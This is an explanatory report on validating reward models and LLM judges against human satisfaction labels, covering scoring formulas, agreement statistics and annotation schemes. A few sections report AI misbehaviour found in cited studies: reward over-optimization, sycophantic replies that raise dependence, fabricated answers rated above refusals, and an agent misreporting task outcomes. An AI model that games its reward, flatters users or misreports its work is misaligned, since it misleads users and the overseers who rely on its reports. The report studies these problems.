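# Validating reward models and raters for conversational AI before deployment

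## What a rater does and what it means to validate one

Companies that build conversational assistants need scores for far more replies than people can read, so they use raters, which are automatic scorers that take a conversation and an assistant's reply and return a number or a choice. A rater can be a reward model, which developers train on human judgments, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to grade replies. Developers use the scores to train assistants, choose between replies, and decide whether a new model is ready for release. Validating a rater means gathering evidence, before using it, that its scores are good enough for the intended use. Developers often compare the scores with human labels of satisfaction with a single turn, meaning one user message and the reply to it.

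In one such turn, a user asked an assistant for help with an anniversary gift and later rated the reply 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. From a short list of reasons, the user picked failure to satisfy the requirement. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a rater on the same turn. The rater, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, was given a summary of how this user had rated earlier conversations. It returned a 3 and the same reason, but its written explanation listed unmet wishes about travel and language learning, which came from the user's other conversations and had nothing to do with the gift.

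The rater was one point off on the scale but on the correct side of the cutoff, since Wang and colleagues count 3 or less as dissatisfied. Its explanation was wrong. How much each of these matters depends on how someone plans to use the 3.

### What the scores are for

The most demanding use of a rater is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant under training, called the policy, writes replies, the rater scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Only score differences between replies to the same prompt matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change which policy is best. Because the policy changes as it learns, the rater has to stay accurate on replies unlike those in its test set, including replies the policy has drifted towards because they score well. Pushing the score up past the point where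 real quality still improves is called over-optimization. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that accuracy on a fixed test is necessary for strong RLHF training but not sufficient.

A rater can also choose among finished replies. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N replies to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and only the order of the scores within a prompt matters, especially at the top, not their absolute level. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four replies have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector picks the 0.90 reply. If a rater gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74. The same rater might still distinguish easy prompts from hard ones very well, and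 so score well in a test that pools all prompts.

To compare two assistants, a developer can run both on the same prompts and compare their average scores. Random errors on single replies mostly average out, and Landesberg grants that pooled agreement can be an appropriate check here. A systematic error does not average out if it favours one of the assistants. For example, if the rater scores long answers too highly and one assistant writes longer ones, adding prompts makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

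Unlike the other uses, approval requires the rater's cutoff to be in the right place, because a release rule such as "no more than one turn in ten dissatisfied" depends on where it falls. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how a rater can rank well and still fail this requirement. Zhu built short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known by construction, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. The judge's totals correlated at 0.921 with the true totals, and it erred on only 4.72% of items. In nearly all of these errors, it wrongly accepted an item. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. This is a minor flaw for ranking answers, but a pass mark on the judge's scores lets through more answers than the same pass mark on the true scores.

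### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model starts life as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a reply into a single number. They then train it on pairs: one prompt, two replies, and a record of which reply a person preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

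P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Training adjusts the network to make the preferences people expressed probable under this formula. It minimises the average of −ln P over the pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the person's choice.

Suppose the model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred reply. If the person preferred A, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the person preferred B, which had only a 27% chance under the formula, the loss is 1.31 and a stronger update lowers A's score relative to B's.

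Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, the probability at 73% and the loss unchanged. Nothing in the training fixes where zero lies, so a score of 1.5 on its own is neither good nor bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that using such a score for safety gating requires an extra calibration step to convert it into a probability. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematics, lists reward modelling among the jobs that require calibrated absolute judgments. That seems too strong for models trained in this way, since the pairs don't supply an absolute level to learn.

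An LLM judge needs no such training. Somebody gives it written instructions, the conversation and the reply, then reads its verdict. The instructions determine what it judges, as preference pairs do for a reward model, and different instructions can make it judge quite different things. Under a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which Lambert reproduces, the judge assesses quality. It sees a question and two answers and decides which assistant followed the instructions and answered better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It is told not to favour an answer for its position or length, and to give a short explanation before a verdict of A, B or tie. Under one of the prompts that Wang and colleagues tested, the judge instead predicts, from 1 to 5, how satisfied the user was with one reply. A 3 counts as dissatisfied and is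 for replies that partially meet the need but have obvious shortcomings, while a 4 is for replies that basically meet the need with minor flaws.

The two prompts also differ in form, since one scores a single reply and the other compares two. Scoring replies separately gives each one a level, which approval needs, and takes only N calls for N replies, but it can produce many ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 score replies from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of replies, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time. When the same model saw both replies and had to choose A, B or tie, it chose a tie on 3.9% of pairs. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels had a preference, the direct comparison picked the reply the labels preferred 78.5% of the time.

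Pairwise judging has drawbacks. Comparing every pair among four replies takes six calls, and among ten it takes 45. A comparison also doesn't measure how good either reply is, so the winner may still be bad. The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one reply was deliberately unhelpful, which inflates the totals somewhat, and Landesberg cites other work in which comparative formats amplified a judge's biases. Still, asking for a comparison directly looks like a good way to choose among replies, though it does not help much with approval.

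### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement stays when someone repeats it under conditions that should not change it. For a rater, that could mean scoring the same reply twice, swapping the order of two replies, or rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. Validity is how well the scores measure what people take them to measure, given how they use the scores. It belongs to an interpretation of the scores, so a rater can be valid for comparing two models but not for approving either.

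*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares reliability without validity to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. A rater that gives every reply a 4 has the same fault. Its scores stay the same when it is run again, the replies are shuffled or the prompt is rephrased, so no consistency check will catch the problem. The rater is still worthless, because it gives a reply that ignored the user's budget the same 4 as one that met it.

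Chen and colleagues turn this into two requirements. A judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant property alone, and it should change when an edit changes that property. They proved that meeting either requirement guarantees nothing about the other, then measured both on seven judges whose task was to spot scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. At settings where the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. This task is narrow and very different from judging user satisfaction, so the figures may not carry over, but the proof that the two requirements are independent still applies.

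Developers often set a judge's temperature, the amount of randomness in its output, to 0. Lambert describes this as a trick for reducing the variance of ratings. It does reduce variance, but the judge can still make the same mistake each time it rates the same response.

Some reliability statistics describe the test set more than the rater. Zhu computed the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a statistic from educational testing that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the true verdicts, so a judge that made no errors would have received almost the same mediocre score. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed from one another, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu's rule is that any statement about the judge itself requires either correct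 labels to compare with or deliberate variation in the judging, such as several phrasings of the prompt.

Validity is harder to quantify. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) borrow a scheme from the social sciences that separates an explicitly defined concept from the indicator used to score cases (here, the rater) and from the resulting scores. The measurement is valid when the scores support conclusions about the concept. They observe that people who use LLM judges typically finish by correlating the scores with some reference metric, which covers only one aspect of validity. The correlation doesn't show whether the reference metric captures the concept or what the consequences of acting on the scores would be.

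Papers in this literature use the terms "validity" and "reliability" loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, treats "judgment validity" as one component of reliability and measures it by agreement with labels. In this report, agreement with human labels is evidence about validity, and that evidence is only as good as the labels.

### Measuring agreement with human labels

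Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the order matches. The difference matters for reward models because their scores have no fixed range. If users label four turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a reward model scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9, the order matches perfectly, so Spearman is 1, but Pearson is 0.79.

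Neither correlation changes when a rater shifts every score by the same amount. If a user labels four turns 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the rater scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, both correlations are 1. But the turn the user gave a 4 now has a 3, so it counts as dissatisfied instead of satisfied.

Pooling can also inflate a correlation. In Landesberg's main data, which has 5,000 prompts with four replies each, the judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall, but at 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Much of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good replies, which doesn't help anyone choose among replies to the same prompt.

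Cohen's kappa works on categories and corrects for luck. Take the observed share of agreement, p, and the share c that would arise by chance if the rater handed out its verdicts at the same rates without looking at the turns. Then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Quadratic weighted kappa extends this to ordered scales by making the penalty grow with the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a 1–5 scale, a one-point miss gets 1/16 of the maximum penalty, a two-point miss gets 4/16, and rating a 1 as a 5 gets all of it. Unlike the correlations, quadratic weighted kappa falls when a rater's scores are shifted up or down, so the harsh rater above gets 0.71.

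F1 on dissatisfied turns ignores the satisfied turns that the rater got right and looks only at the search for trouble. It combines precision (of the turns the rater flagged, how many were really dissatisfied) with recall (of the dissatisfied turns, how many it flagged):

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A small example shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose eight of ten turns are labeled satisfied and two dissatisfied, and a rater calls all ten satisfied. It matches eight labels, so its accuracy is 80%. Chance agreement is also 80%, because a rater that always answers "satisfied" matches those eight turns regardless of their content. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0. F1 for the dissatisfied class is also 0, because the rater finds neither dissatisfied turn. Correlation is undefined because the rater's output never varies. The table compares this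 rater with two others on the same ten turns.

| Rater | Accuracy | Kappa | F1 on dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls all ten satisfied | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags two turns, one of them correctly | 80% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Calls all ten dissatisfied | 20% | 0 | 0.33 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the useless rater in the top row from the moderately useful one below it. F1 can also mislead, because the rater in the bottom row scores 0.33 by flagging everything regardless of content.

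Real data are about this lopsided. In Wang and colleagues' data, users labelled 6,799 of 8,060 turns as satisfied and 1,261 as not, so labelling every turn satisfied would score 84% accuracy, and flagging every turn as dissatisfied would earn an F1 of 0.27. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, report a similar balance in English conversations, where 17.8% of users' own labels were dissatisfied. A rater with an accuracy in the low eighties on data like these may not be detecting dissatisfaction at all.

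### Satisfaction is not correctness

Every statistic above compares a rater with labels, and a satisfaction label records a user's reaction. Suppose a traveller asks when the last train home leaves. The assistant immediately answers 23:40, names the platform, and suggests a café nearby. The traveller is pleased and gives the reply a 5, but the last train left at 22:55. The label accurately records the traveller's satisfaction, so a rater that predicts a 5 has done what its developers intended, even though it has given a high score to a false answer.

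This can happen even when users are not fooled. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mix of true answers, fabricated answers and, for most participants, refusals, and asked them to rate their satisfaction with each from 1 to 5. True answers scored about three quarters of a point higher than fabricated ones, so satisfaction carries some information about truth. But true and fabricated answers together averaged nearly two points higher than refusals. Participants preferred the fabrications to refusals even though they rated them as less accurate than the true answers. A rater that accurately predicted these satisfaction ratings would reward an assistant for guessing when it should admit that it does not know.

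Satisfaction can also diverge from safety, at least if safety includes harm to the user's relationships with other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either did or did not take their side by default. Those whose assistant took their side rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, but they were also 10% less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they had been in the right. The study measured perceived quality rather than satisfaction itself, but raters are trained on this kind of rating.

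Helpfulness is more closely related to satisfaction, but the two can still differ. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, found that users were sometimes dissatisfied with completed tasks and sometimes believed that failed tasks were done, in some cases because the agent had misreported the outcome. The users were simulated, so this is weaker evidence than the two studies with people. It still suggests that a developer who cares about task success, truth or harm as well as satisfaction needs separate labels for each and has to check the rater against each.

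## How turn-level satisfaction labels are made

Researchers make a turn-level satisfaction label by choosing a conversation, showing some or all of it to a person, asking that person to score one reply, and usually merging several people's scores. Every step affects the final score, so the same reply can get a 1 under one set of instructions and a 5 under another.

Asking users to rate every reply interrupts the conversation. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, call this a dilemma. Researchers can have people rate made-up tasks in a laboratory, or they can take real conversations and ask outside annotators to imagine being the user. Schmitt and colleagues chose annotators, as did the two groups whose schemes came next.

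### From Interaction Quality to USS

Schmitt and colleagues had three advanced students score 4,885 exchanges on a scale from 1 to 5. The exchanges came from 200 recorded calls to Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University telephone system that gave out bus times in Pittsburgh. The researchers called the score Interaction Quality instead of user satisfaction. Users' own ratings also reflect things like a dislike of the synthetic voice, and they expected outside annotators to ignore these and focus on how the dialogue went.

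*A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus of the CMU Let's Go* (Schmitt, Ultes and Minker, 2012) defines Interaction Quality as the quality of the interaction up to each exchange. The full scoring rules appear in Ulm University's *Updated Parameterized & Annotated CMU Let’s Go Database (LEGOv2)*. Every call starts at 5, and the score normally moves by at most one point from one exchange to the next. Annotators can take off two points for a burst of anger, or go straight to 1 if the caller hangs up in frustration. If a call has gone badly for a long time, its score should recover slowly. When the caller starts an unrelated query, annotators ignore the history, except that the first score of the new query must repeat the last score of the old one.

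A score of 2 can therefore mean a bad reply, or a decent reply after several bad ones. This suited Schmitt and colleagues, who wanted to notice a call going wrong in time to change strategy or hand it to a human operator, but it makes the score much less useful for finding the reply at fault. When they ranked the features that best predicted the score, nearly all of the top ten were totals over the call so far, such as how often the speech recogniser had rejected the caller's words.

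In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues at Amazon replaced the running score with a scheme called Response Quality for the voice assistant Alexa. Annotators could see the whole conversation but judged each reply separately. The researchers told them to consider how the user followed up, for instance by rephrasing the request or expressing frustration. A 1 meant the assistant had not understood the user's goal, and a 2 meant it had understood the goal but done nothing to meet it. A 3, 4 or 5 meant it had met the goal partly, mostly or completely.

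Later that year, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) revised the upper part of the scale. A 3 now also covered replies that only explained how the user could get the request fulfilled. A 4, which had meant an incomplete success, now meant that the assistant had done what the user wanted but had said more than the user asked for or had needed extra turns. A 5 required the assistant to satisfy the request completely and efficiently.

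Giving a lower mark for saying too much makes sense for a voice assistant, because the user has to listen to the extra words. It seems less suitable for a chat assistant helping someone plan a holiday, where an unrequested warning about visas could be the most useful part of the reply.

The Amazon researchers thought that keeping a running score was too much work for annotators when a conversation jumps between topics. They tested the Response Quality and Interaction Quality schemes on Alexa conversations, with three annotators for each. Scores correlated at 0.94 among the Response Quality annotators but at only 0.20 among the Interaction Quality annotators. The Interaction Quality annotators also had to mark where each new task began, and their agreement on this was low, with a kappa of 0.16.

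The running score seems to work better when conversations have a single purpose. The students who scored the bus calls reached a correlation of 0.72, and Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore (2017), in *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, reported 0.72 and 0.66 on 120 dialogues from two customer-service applications. The Amazon result is good evidence against using Interaction Quality for a general assistant, but not against the scheme as a whole.

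The third scheme was used for the User Satisfaction Simulation (USS) dataset. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, hired 40 annotators to label 6,800 conversations on five levels. They reused Amazon's revised wording almost unchanged, including the rating of 4 for a reply that succeeds but says too much or takes extra turns. The main difference is that annotators judged the user's satisfaction from the conversation so far, before seeing the user's next message, because the goal was to build simulated users, whose satisfaction must be set before they react.

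### One conversation under the three schemes

Suppose a user asks an assistant one evening to set an alarm for seven. The assistant sets it for 7 p.m. the next day. The user says it should be 7 a.m., and the assistant answers that it can't change an existing alarm. The user then asks it to cancel that alarm and set one for 7 a.m. The assistant does both and adds tomorrow's weather forecast. The table shows the labels a careful annotator might choose under each scheme.

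| Assistant's reply | Interaction Quality | Response Quality (revised) | USS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the alarm for 7 p.m. | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Says it can't change the alarm | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixes the alarm and adds the weather | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The schemes differ most on the first reply. Under Response Quality, the annotator knows from the user's correction that the assistant misunderstood, so the reply gets a 1. Under USS, the annotator sees only the request and the reply, and 7 p.m. is a possible reading of "seven", so the reply can get a 5. Interaction Quality also counts the correction, because an exchange consists of the system's output and the user's response. But the score starts at 5, and an ordinary mistake can lower it only to 4.

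All three schemes give the last reply a 4, but for different reasons. The Interaction Quality score rises from 3 because the problem is solved. Response Quality and USS deduct a point for the forecast and the extra turns. Under Amazon's first wording, the reply would have scored 5 because it completely met the user's goal.

If scores below 3 count as dissatisfied, this conversation has two dissatisfied turns under Response Quality, one under USS and none under Interaction Quality. A rater that flags only the second reply would match the USS labels perfectly but miss one of the two dissatisfied turns under Response Quality.

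### Sampling conversations

The choice of conversations largely determines how many dissatisfied turns a dataset contains. For Response Quality, Bodigutla and colleagues drew 30,500 turns at random from 26 kinds of Alexa task, and 90% of the turns came from tasks that Alexa handles in a single turn. For USS, Sun and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over five existing collections and threw out every conversation without a negative emotion. The share of unhappy users in USS therefore doesn't show how often people are unhappy with such systems.

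Satisfaction labels from the same service can change within a year. In *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus*, Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues (2015) extended a set of 200 Let's Go calls from 2006 with 201 calls from 2007, labeled under the same guidelines. The average score was 3.39 in the older calls and 4.46 in the newer ones, and Ultes and colleagues suggest that the system had been updated in between. A developer who tests a rater on last year's labels may likewise be using a test set with far more dissatisfied turns than the current assistant produces.

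### What the annotator sees

A user's follow-up can reveal a failure that the reply alone doesn't show. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) used about 891,000 Alexa sessions, with one turn in each labelled by annotators. In one of its examples, a user asks to call Chris, Alexa calls Chris, and the user says "stop" and asks for Christina. The reply looks correct until the user interrupts, and the turn is labelled dissatisfied.

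Follow-ups can also be misleading. In another example, Alexa can't place a call and explains which numbers it can reach, and the user thanks it. The turn is labeled "satisfied" on the grounds that the user understands the limitation. It looks like a 2 as the Response Quality scale is worded, since Alexa understood the request but did nothing to fulfil it. The user may not have minded, or may have been being polite.

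Many users give no clear sign of dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues used 824 messages from conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them, and tested how well models could detect that dissatisfaction from the user's next message. They scored models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model ranks dissatisfied turns above the rest. Guessing would score 17.8%. Given only the next message, the best model scored 33.1%, and the same model scored 32.0% when given only the assistant's reply. The dataset is small and human annotators might do better, but much dissatisfaction probably never shows in the user's next message.

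Whether annotators should see the follow-up depends on how the rater will be used. A rater that monitors finished conversations can use the follow-up too, and Kachuee and colleagues' model used up to two later turns. A rater that chooses between candidate replies has no follow-up to use, because the user hasn't answered any of them. If the labels depend on follow-ups, that rater will get some turns wrong for lack of information, however good it is. The USS approach avoids this mismatch, but it gives high scores to replies that only look right.

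Interaction Quality and Response Quality annotators also listened to the audio. Ultes and colleagues gave theirs an online form with the complete call, a recording of each caller utterance, and a recording of the whole call. An annotator with audio can hear that the caller said "Christina" when the speech recogniser wrote "Chris". They can also hear an angry tone of voice, which can affect their labels but which a text-only rater can't detect. USS annotators had only text, which is closer to what a chat assistant's rater works with.

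The amount of context Amazon gave annotators also varied. Response Quality annotators could use the full conversation, while those for the Kachuee data saw the target turn and a few turns around it. A short excerpt is quicker to read, which matters for 891,000 sessions. It probably contains everything relevant to a request like "cancel alarm", but it may not in a long chat. If a user mentions being vegetarian in the first message and gets a steak recipe in the tenth reply, an annotator who sees only the last few turns may give the recipe a 5.

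### Scale wording and the cutoff

The 2011 paper describes an Interaction Quality score of 4 as "good", but the published database describes it as "slightly unsatisfied". By the database's wording, only a 5 means the user is satisfied.

The cutoff between satisfied and dissatisfied matters even more. The Amazon researchers and Sun and colleagues count 3 and above as satisfied, whereas Wang and colleagues count 3 as dissatisfied. About 83% of all labels in USS are 3s, so switching from Sun and colleagues' cutoff to Wang and colleagues' would raise the share of dissatisfied turns from roughly 9% to 92%. Before pooling labels from different datasets or comparing raters' F1 scores across them, it is important to check where the cutoff lies and what a 3 meant to the annotators.

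There may be so many 3s partly because the scale only fits turns where the user has a request to fulfil. In one of the five collections in USS, an assistant interviews people about their taste in films. The assistant is mostly not trying to do something for the user, and only 63 of the collection's 6,860 labels are above 3. Annotators had to pick a number, and they probably picked the middle one when the question didn't apply.

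Kachuee and colleagues published an example for each score from the Amazon instructions. In the example for a 3, the user asks for a song for the baby, and Alexa names an add-on that can help and offers to enable it. In the example for a 4, the user asks for tomorrow's temperature, and Alexa gives it and adds that it will be cloudy. The examples are all short voice commands, so they would be little help to someone grading a reply of several paragraphs.

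### Combining several annotators' scores

Most of these projects asked at least three people to rate each turn, but they handled disagreement differently, such as when three annotators gave the same reply scores of 1, 2 and 5.

For Interaction Quality, the final label is the median, 2. A majority vote wasn't practical because all three students gave different scores on 21% of exchanges. Schmitt and colleagues also tried rounding the mean, which would make this label a 3. They preferred the median because it matched an individual annotator's score 70% of the time on average, against 61% for the rounded mean. That comparison favours the median, because the median of three scores is always a score that one of the annotators gave, and the rounded mean often isn't.

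For Response Quality, Bodigutla and colleagues used the mean without rounding, which is 2.67 here. Sun and colleagues would have sent the turn to a fourth annotator. They also removed the work of annotators who disagreed with the others too often, and reported a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.574. Removing these annotators raises the agreement figure, whether they were careless or honestly saw things differently.

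Kachuee and colleagues treated each annotation as a separate sample instead of combining scores, so the example would appear in their data as two dissatisfied samples and one satisfied sample. This preserves the disagreement, and a model trained on the data can learn that such a reply has about a one in three chance of satisfying someone. It also limits the possible accuracy, because a rater that gives this reply one verdict can match at most two of the three labels.

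### From turns to whole conversations

One rating for a whole conversation costs less than a rating for every turn, but it doesn't show which reply caused a problem. Schmitt and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to infer turn ratings from whole-conversation ratings, and the models did little better than chance. Predicting users' ratings of whole conversations from turn labels is easier, and two Amazon studies have done it.

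In the 2019 study, ten users, half of them novices, pursued 40 goals that each took several turns. They rated every finished conversation from 1 to 5, producing 1,042 ratings. Bodigutla and colleagues first trained a model on the 30,500 turns with Response Quality labels. They then used it to score each turn in the new conversations, and gave the average to a second model that predicted the user's overall rating. Adding the average raised the share of conversations that the second model correctly sorted into satisfied and dissatisfied from 68% to 79%.

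The improvement is less impressive than it looks. A simpler linear model reached 73% without the turn ratings, so the gain over the best alternative was six points. The test set had only about a hundred conversations, and each figure had an uncertainty of five to seven points. The correlation with users' ratings rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

An average also treats all turns as equally important. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user tries to find out about a film, play its soundtrack and book a ticket. The annotators' labels for the twelve turns average 3.08, just on the satisfied side. Five of the turns earned a 5, three of them for opening or closing an app. But the soundtrack was wrong, the assistant never found a showing, and the user was dissatisfied with the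 conversation.

The 2020 model predicts the turn labels and the user's overall rating together, and learns how much weight to give each turn. The researchers trained and tested it on 3,129 conversations with 20,167 turns, covering 28 kinds of task and two dialogue systems. The model's predictions correlated at 0.70 with users' overall ratings. On the same data, the correlation was 0.63 for the 2019 method, which uses a plain average, and 0.43 for a neural network without turn labels.

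Most of the increase from 0.43 had little to do with turn labels. The new model also used sentence embeddings, which represent what the user and the assistant said as numbers, and the weaker network did not. A similar network with the embeddings but without turn labels reached 0.66, and the uncertainty on these figures was about 0.06. In the film example, the learned weights ranged only from 0.073 to 0.090, when equal weights would have been 0.083. Turn labels probably help predict how people feel about a whole conversation, but these studies don't show that they help much. A developer who needs to know about whole conversations should still collect some ratings of them.

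### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Some newer datasets, including that of Wang and colleagues, go back to asking the user. Their test set covers 90 users and 6,474 turns, on planning recipes, gifts and trips, and on learning a skill. Users know what they wanted, including things they never wrote down, so the label doesn't depend on a stranger's guess. Users also pick reasons for low scores, which help a developer tell apart two replies that both got a 2.

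These labels are hard to check. A second person can't say whether a user's rating of 3 was correct, so the usual agreement statistics don't apply. People also use the scale differently, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. Wang and colleagues deal with this by adjusting predicted scores to each user's past ratings. Collecting ratings from users is also expensive, because each new assistant writes new replies that need new ratings. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, PersTurnBench, is an attempt to let a rater supply these scores instead.

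Other projects label conversations that already exist. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) starts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and language models, and uses written rubrics to label every turn satisfied, dissatisfied or neither. The "neither" label improves on the five-point scales in one respect, because it doesn't group turns with no sign of satisfaction with mediocre replies. The project then kept only conversations with at least one dissatisfied turn, so its data can't show how common dissatisfaction is.

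*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) describes a cheaper method for conversations about programming. A DeepSeek language model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and people then reviewed the scores, treating a complaint in the user's next message as a sign of dissatisfaction and thanks as a sign of satisfaction. The reviewers agreed with the model's scores in over 87% of cases, but this is raw agreement, so it could be high simply because most replies were fine. Testing an LLM judge on these labels is also circular, because it largely measures agreement with another LLM judge.

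The largest of the new datasets derives its satisfaction labels from emotion labels. Bian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Joint Dialogue Satisfaction, Emotion Recognition, and Emotion State Transition*, built 90,000 Chinese customer-service conversations by transcribing calls to a telecom company and imitating them. Annotators gave each of about 1.6 million user utterances one of seven emotion labels. A script then converted gratitude to satisfied, no emotion to neutral, and worry, anger, insult, disappointment and anxiety to dissatisfied. Two graduate students reviewed the results and corrected errors.

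The script produces consistent labels with little effort, and anyone can trace a label back to the emotion behind it. But emotion is a poor substitute for satisfaction in this setting. About 96% of the utterances have no emotion, so a customer who says "okay" counts as neutral whether the answer was exactly right or useless. Worry accounts for two thirds of the dissatisfied labels. People who call a telecom company are often worried about a bill or a broken connection before anyone answers, and the label doesn't distinguish that worry from unhappiness with the service.

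Bian and colleagues also changed the balance of the data for their experiments. They kept almost all of the satisfied utterances and over half of the dissatisfied ones, but only 10,892 of the roughly 1.5 million neutral ones, which raised the dissatisfied share from 3% to 56%. On this data, the best model, a version of Llama 2, reached an average F1 of 0.82 across the three labels. The same model could raise far more false alarms in ordinary calls, where neutral utterances outnumber dissatisfied ones by more than thirty to one.

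## How well outside annotators and logged feedback match users' own ratings

An outside annotator's label is a guess about how the user felt, and the most direct check is to ask the user about the same turn. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) did this for search conversations in Chinese in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. Over 45 days, 51 people at a university brought their own questions to a chat service, where 25 others played the assistant, looking up answers and writing replies. After each conversation, the user rated every reply and then the whole session from 0 to 4. Nine annotators, in groups of three, later rated conversations from the same collection while trying to put themselves in the user's place.

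The median of the three annotators' ratings matched the user's rating exactly on 39% of turns and 33% of sessions. Annotators and users often differed only over whether a reply was a 3 (satisfied) or a 4 (very satisfied). When Chu and colleagues merged those two grades, agreement rose to 68% on turns and 62% on sessions. These higher figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they may seem, because merging grades can only raise agreement and some of the matches happened by chance.

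The annotators also disagreed with each other, so Chu and colleagues had them revise their ratings, first after learning which items they disagreed on, then after seeing each other's ratings, and, for whole sessions, after talking together. On sessions, this raised the annotators' Fleiss kappa from −0.13 to 0.96, almost perfect agreement, but their exact agreement with users started at 33% and never passed 38%. High agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that their labels match what users felt.

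Majority voting also discarded some accurate labels. When Chu and colleagues reduced the ratings to satisfied or not satisfied, the user's own rating matched the lone dissenter's on 34% of the turns where annotators disagreed.

In 33 conversations, the user's and annotators' ratings differed by at least two grades, and in 29 of these the user gave the lower rating. Eight of those users complained that replies were too short to be useful, and three that they were too long. Others mentioned slow replies, one-sided or outdated information, poor relevance or an aggressive tone, and eight gave no reason. The annotators may have missed so many of these problems because they read finished transcripts and didn't have to wait for the replies or use the answers, and a rater trained on their labels would probably miss them too.

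Annotators were better at ranking turns. When a user had rated two turns differently, the annotators' combined ratings put them in the same order as the user 74% of the time. This is encouraging for best-of-N selection, but a selector compares replies to the same message, and the two turns here could answer different questions.

Agreement looks stronger in Amazon's 2019 study of the Response Quality scheme. Eight users pursued set goals with Alexa and rated its replies, and three annotators scored 950 of the same turns. Bodigutla and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the annotators' average and the users' ratings, compared with 0.32 for the older Interaction Quality scheme.

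These figures aren't directly comparable with Chu and colleagues' 68%, because a constant difference in harshness between annotators and users doesn't affect a correlation. The task was also easier. It's usually obvious whether Alexa has set a timer, and the annotators could hear the audio and see how the user followed up. I expect lower agreement on long, open-ended chats.

In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had outside crowdworkers rate 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The relevance of single replies correlated at 0.56 with the worker's overall impression of the conversation, and their interestingness at 0.36. Still, 43% of irrelevant replies came from conversations that the workers found satisfactory overall. The workers also found 64% of inefficient conversations satisfactory,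 whereas the revised Response Quality scale takes off a point for extra turns.

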